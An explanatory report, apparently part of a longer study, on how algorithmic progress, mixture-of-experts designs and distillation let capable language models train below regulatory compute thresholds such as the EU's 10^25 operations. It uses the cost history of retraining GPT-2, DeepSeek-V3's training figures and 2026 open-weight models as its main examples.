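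How fast today's thresholds are losing their meaning depends on how much newer methods improve on those of about 2023, for models trained with 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The gains over LSTMs don't measure this, because large models were already transformers and developers already knew Chinchilla's rule when the European Union chose 10^25. To measure the improvement directly, someone would have to train a model with the old method at that scale. At 10^26 operations this would cost about $70 million, before any runs to tune the settings. Companies that train models of this size could make such comparisons, but regulators and universities mostly could not.

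If a few large changes produce most of the algorithmic gain, a compute threshold may track capability well for years and then much less well once developers adopt a new architecture. A regulator who adjusted the threshold by the average past rate of progress would lower it too soon in years with little progress and too late after a breakthrough.

If algorithmic gains grow with scale, a legal cap on training compute would stay effective for longer, because it would block the larger runs where those gains are greater. An ordinary threshold still allows such runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A reaches T, better algorithms don't increase capability unless compute also increases.

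Forethought quantifies a milder version of this claim, using earlier results from Gundlach and colleagues. Algorithmic gains from 2017 to 2025 are 21,400-fold if compute grows as it actually did, but only 155-fold if every run stays at 10^18 operations. Forethought concludes that a compute cap would need less support from research restrictions than its advocates have assumed. The calculation excludes better training data, which gave Patel and Han a 12-fold gain without any run above 10^19 operations.

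## Retraining GPT-2 from 2019 to 2026

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, gives a more direct measure of progress than a fitted curve, because developers have repeatedly trained new models to its level and published the cost. The usual estimate for the original training run is $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, formerly the head of AI at Tesla, trained a model to the same level for $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 590 in seven years, or about 2.5 times per year.

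### The $43,000 estimate

The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, calculates the cost of training it as 32 TPU v3 chips × 168 hours × $8 per hour, using details from a Reddit thread and an online model description. The figure covers one training run at cloud prices and excludes staff and failed experiments.

The word "chips" is probably a slip for "devices". Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives Google's price for a TPU v3 device, which holds four chips, as $8 an hour. 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* mentions a reported cost of $256 an hour, the price of 32 such devices. If OpenAI had used only 32 chips, the bill would have been about $11,000, and the cost would since have fallen about 150-fold.

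The number of operations is less certain than the price. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text, or roughly 10 billion tokens, and made several passes over it but did not report how many. Gundlach assumes 10 passes, while the Epoch AI estimate he quotes uses 20. With 10 passes, the usual formula gives 6 × 1.5 billion × 100 billion = 9 × 10^20 operations, about 1/11,000 of the European threshold.

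### llm.c and nanochat

Karpathy first retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter design in July 2024 with llm.c, a compact training program. According to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), the run took 24 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost $672. The new model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending for a short passage, but Karpathy warned that the evaluation was not comprehensive.

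The second program, nanochat, trains a small chatbot from start to finish and does not copy GPT-2's design. Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that, at the program's launch in October 2025, four hours of training for about $100 produced a model that could hold a conversation, but beating GPT-2 took 12 hours. By 29 January 2026, Karpathy had cut the time needed to beat GPT-2 to 3.04 hours, at $24 an hour for the same kind of machine.

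"GPT-2 level" here means a CORE score above 0.256525, the original model's score. CORE averages 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 1. nanochat's *Leaderboard* ranks programs by how fast they train a model to this level on eight H100 chips.

In February, 8-bit numbers and larger batches of text cut the training time to 2.76 hours. In March, a switch to ClimbMix, a text collection from Nvidia, cut it to 2.02 hours. Karpathy then let AI agents propose and test changes to the code for two days. They found about 20 improvements, which reduced the time to 1.80 hours, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). The latest entry RepoPilot lists, from 14 March 2026, is 1.65 hours. At $24 an hour, that run costs about $40, less than a thousandth of the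 original cost.

### Chips, software, data and algorithms

The table shows the number of operations in each run separately from the price per operation. The operation counts are estimates. The llm.c count assumes 30 billion training tokens, and the nanochat count comes from documentation on Mintlify. Top speeds are for 16-bit numbers.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | llm.c, July 2024 | nanochat, January 2026 |
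|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $43,000 | $672 | $73 |
| Hardware | 32 TPU v3 devices | 8 H100 chips | 8 H100 chips |
| Training time | 168 hours | 24 hours | 3.04 hours |
| Operations | 9 × 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Share of top speed achieved | 11% | 41% | 46% |
| Cost per 10^18 operations | $48 | $2.40 | $1.80 |

From 2019 to 2026, the number of operations needed to retrain GPT-2 fell about 22-fold, and the price of each operation fell about 26-fold. The price fell because a dollar spent renting hardware bought about six times as much peak speed, and the software used about four times as large a share of that speed. Most of the drop in price per operation came before 2024. Since then, nearly all of the saving has come from needing fewer operations.

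If OpenAI trained on its text 20 times instead of 10, the original run took twice as many operations, and each cost half as much. Fewer operations would then account for a factor of 45 in the 590-fold saving, and cheaper operations for a factor of 13.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a finer split, with factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from software that uses the hardware better, 5 from learning algorithms and 8 from data. Multiplying the first two gives a factor of 15 from cheaper operations, and multiplying the last two gives a factor of 40 from needing fewer operations, which is within the range above. But the split between algorithms and data is a guess that the author did not check in detail.

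Gundlach divides the fall up to 2024 into factors of about 10 from chips, 3 from fewer operations and a remainder of a little over 2 from software. The chip factor is probably too high because it is based on an H100 speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the 16-bit speed that Karpathy's program could use. Correcting this halves the chip factor to about 5.5 and doubles the remainder to about 4.5.

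The effect of data is the hardest to isolate. Karpathy trained both of his models on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and llm.c needed less than a third of the tokens that GPT-2 probably processed. Some of that reduction came from not training on the same text repeatedly, and OpenAI could have avoided that repetition in 2019 with a larger collection. Gundlach thinks the quality of the text accounts for a factor of 2 to 4. FineWeb-Edu may also suit HellaSwag particularly well without being better for every task. Nanochat's switch to ClimbMix is a cleaner comparison, and it cut training time by 27%.

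A 2019 law with a threshold of 5 × 10^20 operations would have covered GPT-2 but not the llm.c model five years later. By January 2026, nanochat's training compute was one-twelfth of that threshold.

### The contest on the small version

OpenAI also released a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that Karpathy reproduced this model in May 2024 for about $20. That run became the starting point for a public speed contest, which Jordan (2024) describes in *Modded-NanoGPT*. Contestants have eight H100 chips and must train a model to a loss of 3.28 on text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 27 equally likely tokens. The rules fix the stream of training text, so contestants cannot gain by choosing better data.

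The first time was 45 minutes. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records up to March 2026, when the time was 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In October 2026 Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reported a run of 6.7 seconds. These are some of the largest steps, along with one that relied on shorter numbers:

| Change | Date | Training time | Speed-up |
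|---|---|---|---|
| Better learning rate and rotary position encoding | June 2024 | 45 to 31.4 minutes | 1.43 |
| Muon optimizer | October 2024 | 31.4 to 24.9 minutes | 1.26 |
| Several updates to the architecture | October 2024 | 22.3 to 15.2 minutes | 1.47 |
| Attention over selected tokens (FlexAttention) | November 2024 | 7.2 to 5.03 minutes | 1.43 |
| 8-bit numbers in more of the model, smaller attention layers | 2026 | 73.8 to 67.8 seconds | 1.09 |
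| Cheaper output calculation, a large lookup table and other changes | 2026 | 67.6 to 39.9 seconds | 1.69 |
| Hints from stored text | October 2026 | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 5.95 |

Muon changes how the training program corrects the parameters. The corrections for one layer form a table of numbers, *G*. The AdamW optimizer scales each entry separately, while Muon treats the table as a whole. *G* can be written as a product *U* × *S* × *V*ᵀ, in which *U* and *V* hold a set of independent directions and *S* holds their strengths. Muon replaces *G* with approximately *U* × *V*ᵀ, which gives every direction about the same strength, so a few strong directions no longer dominate the correction. Calculating *U* × *V*ᵀ exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication. According to Jordan, the model then learns as much from about two thirds of the text, and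 the extra arithmetic adds less than 2% to the training time.

FlexAttention is a software tool for skipping many of the comparisons between tokens. The contestant who adopted it compared each token only with a limited stretch of earlier text. METR classes this as a fairly shallow contribution, since most of the work was moving to an existing tool. The factor of 31 is roughly the product of 6.7 from borrowed techniques, 3.0 from heavily adapted ones, and 1.6 from ideas invented during the contest.

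Nearly all of the speed-up came from doing less arithmetic. By early 2025 the record run needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 14-fold reduction, and the time fell 15-fold. Gundlach estimates that everything other than fewer operations contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the contest up to early 2026. The starting program already used the chips well, so contestants had little to gain from software that ran the same operations faster.

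METR cites a much larger estimate by Parker Whitfill that training on the same hardware had become 707 times as fast since 2019. Most of the difference comes from the years before the contest. Gundlach estimates a tenfold saving from data for the small GPT-2. Multiplying 31 by that saving and by his software factor of 2.25 gives about 700.

### Reaching a loss by looking text up

The drop to 6.7 seconds shows how far contestants can tune a program to a single target. Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from *Moby-Dick*, *The Merchant of Venice* and a few other texts, its loss is between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints.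 Brunborg says most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary phrases, such as those in birthday wishes and advertisements.

Predicting stored phrases lowers the average loss, but the model may not answer questions as well as the small GPT-2. The 31-fold speed-up by March 2026 is therefore a safer measure of progress than the 400-fold speed-up since the start.

The table would also add little to the total measured against a compute threshold. Building it means counting sequences, which takes little floating-point arithmetic, and the usual formula for training compute covers only the neural network.

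### Discovery costs more than retraining

The $73 covers only the running of a finished training recipe. Karpathy could draw on seven years of published research, free software and ready-made text collections, and he took most of nanochat's improvements from the speed contest. OpenAI had none of these in 2019. Its $43,000 also excludes research, so both figures understate the cost of first reaching GPT-2's level by each method.

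In July 2026 METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the contest costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, the roughly 340 such steps in a 31-fold speed-up would have cost about $850,000, although the early steps were probably cheaper. The 45-minute run that these steps shortened costs $18 at nanochat's hourly rate. AI agents did not yet make the search for improvements much cheaper. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary runs, METR estimated that people become more cost-effective than agents once the budget exceeds somewhere between $0 and $3,000.

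The cost of retraining matters more for a compute threshold once a method is public. Contestants publish their code, so a newcomer can use the result without repeating the search. If a company keeps its methods secret, newcomers get them later, and competitors have to pay for some of the discovery themselves.

### From 124 million parameters to larger models

GPT-2 is a weak model by current standards, and nanochat's January run used 1/250,000 as many operations as the European threshold. We can infer little about frontier models from GPT-2's cost history unless the same improvements also work at a much larger scale. Some algorithmic gains grow with scale, while others disappear.

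Several tests show that many of these improvements still help in moderately larger models. Jordan scaled the October 2024 contest program up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score for $233, compared with $576 for llm.c at the same hourly price. The program thus cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, whereas on the small model it was about 3.5 times as fast as llm.c. The two comparisons use different tests, but Gundlach also finds similar gains at both sizes, slightly larger for the small model.

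Karpathy found that some improvements from the contest did not help nanochat, and that the best value of one optimizer setting changed with model size. Settings tuned for a model with 124 million parameters may therefore bring no gain at 1.5 billion. Jordan thinks logit softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's output scores can become, is also unlikely to work at scale.

Of the contest's improvements, Muon has the best evidence of usefulness at a much larger scale. According to METR, two large Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5, both use it. Their developers evidently found it worth adopting, but that does not show that it saved as much compute as in the contest. Jordan and Gundlach compared the contest's improvements as a whole only on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

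## DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model trained below the European threshold

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model with more than 400 times as many parameters as GPT-2. On most tests it equalled or beat Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta had released, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Meta's model took nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 operations to train, while DeepSeek's took a third of the threshold. The main difference is that DeepSeek-V3, like Nemotron 3 Ultra, is a mixture of experts and uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

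### Eight experts out of 256

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a dense model such as Llama 3.1, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have 256 experts to choose from, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A token goes through such a layer as follows:

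1. The router, a small table of parameters, turns the 7,168 numbers that represent the token into a score for each expert.
2. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token. A shared expert, which handles every token, processes it too.
3. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to the chosen experts with higher scores.

The router in the next layer makes a new choice, and the next token may go to eight different experts.

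The parameter counts in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) show that DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. In 58 of its layers, there are 257 experts with 44 million parameters each and an attention part with 187 million, for a total of 11.5 billion per layer. A token uses only nine of the experts and the attention part, which together have about 580 million parameters, or 5% of the layer. That comes to 34 billion across the 58 layers. Three ordinary layers and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back bring the total to about 37 billion.

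Extra experts give the model more room to store what it learns without adding operations per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier model that uses two of its eight experts for each token. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token. Its answers were about as good as those of Llama 2 70B, a dense model that needs five times as many operations per token.

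The router can also send most tokens to a few experts. The chips that hold those experts then fall behind while others sit idle, and the rarely used experts learn little. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the model's measured error, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score. The training program lowers the adjustment when the expert is overloaded and raises it when the expert is underused. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their results get.

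### The cost in memory and communication

A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. In 16-bit numbers, DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up about 1,250 gigabytes, which would fill 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A dense model with 37 billion parameters does the same amount of arithmetic per token and would fit on one such chip. Training takes even more memory, because the chips also have to store the corrections to the parameters.

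The experts are spread over many machines, so in every layer the chips must send each token to its experts and collect the results. DeepSeek trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time on communication as on arithmetic. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled the work so that the chips could calculate for one batch of text while exchanging data for another. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor for which the company removed the four-machine limit and redesigned how it divides the work.

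These delays can be large even in recent systems. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training AI models, cites a case in which communication took 32% of training time. It suggests multiplying the usual compute estimate for such models by 1.4 to 2 to allow for the overhead. That adjustment makes sense for estimating electricity use or cost, but it does not belong in a count for a compute threshold, because a chip waiting for data performs no operations.

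### A comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

For a mixture of experts, the formula for training compute uses the number of parameters in use per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well over the threshold, but the chips never perform most of those operations.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the corresponding figures for Meta's model. The chip-hours come from DeepSeek and from Willison, who noted that Meta used 11 times as many as DeepSeek. Both costs use DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip-hour.

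| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2024 | July 2024 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters in use per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training operations | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | About 31 million |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $5.6 million | About $61 million |
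| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge and reasoning) | 75.9% | 73.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2% | 73.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 24.5% |

DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but Meta's report gives the same scores for Llama on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Some of DeepSeek-V3's lead in mathematics came from further training on the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. Before that training, DeepSeek-V3 was already ahead of Llama, with 61.6% against 49.0% on a similar mathematics test and 87.1% against 84.4% on MMLU.

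The two companies trained their models on nearly the same amount of text, so almost all of the 11.5-fold difference in operations comes from the number of parameters used for each token. But the mixture of experts alone does not explain why DeepSeek-V3 performed as well as Llama. Better training text may have helped a great deal, but nobody outside the company can measure how much because DeepSeek described its text only in general terms.

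Llama was also easy to beat on efficiency because Meta chose a dense design over a mixture of experts, expecting training to be more stable. The gap between the two models therefore partly reflects Meta's caution, as well as five months of progress.

With a threshold of 10^25 operations, a regulator who wanted to cover every model as capable as Llama 3.1 405B would have missed DeepSeek-V3, unless the European Commission used its power to designate individual models below that level. The estimate of DeepSeek-V3's training compute would have to be three times too low for the model to reach the threshold. Anyone can count the parameters, since DeepSeek published them, but the number of training tokens is the company's own figure, and it would have to be 45 trillion instead of 14.8 trillion.

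Estimating the total from chip-hours gives a less clear answer. In 2.788 million hours, the chips could have performed 5 × 10^24 operations at half their top 16-bit speed, or 9.9 × 10^24 at half their top 8-bit speed, which is just under the threshold. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in 8 bits, so a regulator who knew only the chip-hours could have thought the model was a borderline case.

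### Savings that the operation count leaves out

Training in 8 bits can double the speed of the multiplications, and in DeepSeek's tests on smaller models it raised the loss by less than 0.25%. Meta, which trained in 16 bits, used 11.5 times as many operations and 11 times as many chip-hours, so both runs did about the same amount of useful arithmetic per chip-hour. The communication between experts, over slower links, probably cancelled most of what DeepSeek gained from shorter numbers. Without 8-bit arithmetic and the overlapping of calculation and communication, the sparse model would still have saved many operations, but less money.

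Another saving applies mainly to inference. A transformer stores numbers about each earlier token in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. Standard attention with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek compresses them to 576, about 57 times fewer, and trains the model to work from the compressed version.

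Other developers had already found ways to shrink this cache, so DeepSeek-V3's advantage over competing models was smaller. Llama 3.1 405B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 126 layers, while DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 in each of 61, which makes its cache about 7 times smaller. A smaller cache lets the same chips serve more users or handle longer texts, but it hardly changes the number of training operations.

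DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the token after the next one. When generating text, the model can predict two tokens at once and then check the second, which is right 85% to 90% of the time. This makes generation about 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek did not publish how much each technique reduced the total cost of training.

### What the $5.6 million covers

The price became widely known in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Many people took the price to mean that DeepSeek had done for under $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

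DeepSeek had claimed much less. Its figure is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Training on the main body of text took 2.664 million of these hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final training as an assistant took 5,000. DeepSeek states in its technical report that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the cost of staff and of buying the chips.

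Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warns against judging the cost of developing such a model by the price of its final training run. Dario Amodei makes the same distinction in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay defending restrictions on selling chips to China. He heads Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek. He cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. At that price per chip, the 2,048 used for DeepSeek-V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy, about seven times the quoted training cost.

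Amodei estimated that the largest American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. If so, DeepSeek was unusually well equipped for a Chinese developer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The final-run price is still the right one for some questions. It is close to what a competitor would pay to repeat the training with a known method, and it is the only part of the cost that corresponds to the 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Dividing the price by that number gives $1.70 per 10^18 operations, more than twice Heim and Koessler's estimate of 70 cents.

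### Was the model ahead of the trend?

Amodei also argued that DeepSeek-V3's low cost was roughly what people should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling about fourfold per year. Leading American models were up to a year old, so matching them should have become three to four times cheaper. He also judged DeepSeek-V3 to be somewhat weaker than those models, enough to halve the cost again. On these estimates, a model costing an eighth as much would have been on trend.

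Amodei said only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, DeepSeek-V3 cost about a fifth as much, which would justify his verdict of "on-trend at best". In DeepSeek's own tests, Claude scored 50.8% on SWE-bench Verified and DeepSeek-V3 scored 42.0%, which supports the claim that Claude was stronger in practical programming.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. Amodei also mentions a 2020 estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.68 per year. At that rate, and with the same allowance for quality, DeepSeek-V3 should have been only 3.4 times cheaper, so it would have beaten the trend. But the older estimate leaves out cheaper hardware and faster software, and Amodei thought progress had sped up since. Anthropic has not published the exact cost of its model. DeepSeek-V3 was probably not a sudden break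 in the trend, but the evidence is too rough to show that it was behind the trend.

In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one reader asked why investors expected Nvidia to earn so much if leading models cost only tens of millions of dollars to train. Part of the answer, which Amodei gives in the essay, is that companies use many more chips for research than for the final training run. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* estimates the share of compute spending that went to final runs at MiniMax and Zhipu. It compares each company's reported compute spending with the estimated cost of the models it released a quarter later.

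Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) disputes another part of Amodei's case, arguing that the restrictions may speed up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's work on communication between chips fits this view, since the export rules led to the H800's slow links. Amodei had already argued that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American companies and that its engineers were just very talented. Both could be partly right, because slow links make efficient communication more valuable even to a company with plenty of chips.

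### Open models of 2026

Most leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now mixtures of experts. The estimates below use the same formula and cover only the main training on text. The figures for Moonshot's two models come from *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K3* (2026). The figures for the South Korean model A.X K1 come from the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). *UberWeb* (2026) gives the estimate for Trinity Large.

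| Model | Total parameters | In use per token | Training tokens | Training operations | Position relative to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| A.X K1 | 519 billion | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below |
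| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Borderline |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – | Over 10^25 from 16 trillion tokens | Probably above |

A.X K1's successor, A.X K2, is probably below the threshold as well. Its developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). At half their top speed, the chips would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations in that time in 16 bits, or 8 × 10^24 in 8 bits.

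DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model when it came out in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. DeepSeek's official documentation (2026) gives the model's size but not its training compute or the amount of training text. The model's download page gives "more than 32T" tokens, and a personal blog post, *The Big Picture*, gives 33 trillion. Another 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken the main training over the European threshold.

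Later training could also have put DeepSeek-V4-Pro above the threshold, if it took more than 3% as much compute as the main run. For DeepSeek-V3, the final stage took only 0.2% of the chip-hours. But for V4, DeepSeek trained several specialised versions with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and then combined them into one model. Amodei wrote in 2025 that companies were rapidly increasing their spending on this kind of training from around $1 million towards hundreds of millions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may therefore be above the threshold, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

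Kimi K3, from July 2026, would pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations if trained on about as much text as Kimi K2, and would reach 2 × 10^25 if trained on as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gave an early outside estimate that the model used 50 billion parameters per token, less than half the 104 billion that Moonshot later published. A regulator relying on that estimate would have calculated that the model crossed the threshold at 33 trillion tokens instead of 16 trillion. An outsider who knows only a sparse model's total size can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

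Developers have used much of the gain in efficiency to build stronger models, as Amodei predicted. Moonshot reports that its newer methods make Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, yet K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token. The largest open models are therefore reaching the European threshold despite their sparse designs, but they remain far below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Kimi K3 would have to be trained on 160 trillion tokens to reach it.

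Models at the level of DeepSeek-V3 stay below both thresholds, and anyone with enough computer memory can run them. Ansari cites an argument that regulating AI through a few large computing companies is partly obsolete, because users of capable open-weight models no longer depend on those companies for access.

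## Distillation and the falling price of running a model

DeepSeek-V3 stayed below the European threshold because it needed few operations for each token. A model can also stay below it by learning from a stronger model's outputs, or by using more computation when it answers questions. A count of the model's training operations includes little of the computation involved in either method, though both have made capabilities much cheaper. One team taught a model to reason through competition mathematics for about $14 of computing time, and the cost of solving a well-known kind of puzzle fell more than a thousandfold between late 2024 and mid-2026.

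### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce all the probabilities that a trained teacher network outputs. These contain more information than the single label, such as "dog", that normally comes with a training photograph. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the teacher gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a dog, 0.06 a wolf, 0.02 a fox, 0.0001 a cat and 10^-10 a turtle. From this one photograph, the student also learns that dogs look more like wolves than like turtles.

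The smallest probabilities hardly affect the student's measured error, so developers often raise the "temperature" *T*, which replaces each probability *p* with *p*^(1/*T*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If these five animals are the only options and *T* is 4, the probabilities become 0.50 for dog, 0.25 for wolf, 0.19 for fox, 0.05 for cat and 0.002 for turtle.

A language model produces such a list of probabilities for every token, but a company's paying customers usually see only the text. The student can still train on that text as if a person had written it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes training on a leading model's written-out reasoning as a dominant low-cost way to give a small model specialised skills.

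### Small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models trained on R1's output. To make the smaller models, DeepSeek trained existing open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of which were worked-out reasoning.

A few weeks later, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere showed with a model called s1 that far fewer examples could be enough. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions chosen from a pool of 59,000, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, which cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. Training on all 59,000 took 394 chip-hours and brought no substantial improvement.

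The table compares these models on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

| Model | Source of its reasoning skill | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning and selected examples | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
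| s1-32B | 1,000 examples from Gemini | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Qwen-32B trained by DeepSeek without a teacher | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | Not published | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For a model of this size, learning from R1 worked much better than practising alone. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) also notes that the distilled models with 32 and 70 billion parameters beat o1-mini on mathematics and coding tasks.

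Small differences in AIME scores mean little, because each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that the distilled 14-billion-parameter model averaged about 70% over repeated tests, but scores from single runs spanned at least 57% to 80%.

A thousand examples cannot teach much mathematics. Qwen had probably learned most of the mathematics already, and the examples showed it how to use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) similarly concludes that models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning after their main training on text.

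Qwen2.5-32B's main training took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, by the usual formula. If R1's examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, distillation added 1.5 × 10^21 operations, or less than 0.05%. Distillation for s1 took at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations, based on what its chips could have performed. The step that turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model therefore barely changed the total that a regulator would look at.

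### Distillation in 2026

Developers now also distil their own models. DeepSeek used on-policy distillation to combine the specialised versions of *DeepSeek-V4* into one model. The student model writes an answer, and the specialists' probabilities for each token show where it should have written something else. The student therefore gets corrections for its own mistakes, which it would not get from copying finished answers.

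The teacher has to process everything the student generates, which adds computation. For a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, this takes about 16 billion operations per token, while training the student takes 24 billion. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) tested a combination of this method and reinforcement learning on models of these sizes. Each training step soon took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the student learned the teacher's more concise reasoning and generated shorter answers.

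*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, could learn from reasoning produced by the commercial models GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Training on this reasoning raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and answers alone raised it only to 3.4%.

The rise on GSM8K probably overstates what the student learned. Meta's own chat version of the same model scores about 78%, so the untrained model's near-zero score must be partly due to a failure to set out answers properly. On MATH, a harder test, the student reached 12% to 16%, compared with 11% from questions and answers alone. So cheap distillation does not bring students of every size close to their teachers.

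Many companies hide their models' full reasoning, which makes the models harder to copy. But *The Distillation Game* found that summaries of the reasoning still helped the student model.

### Who pays for the teacher

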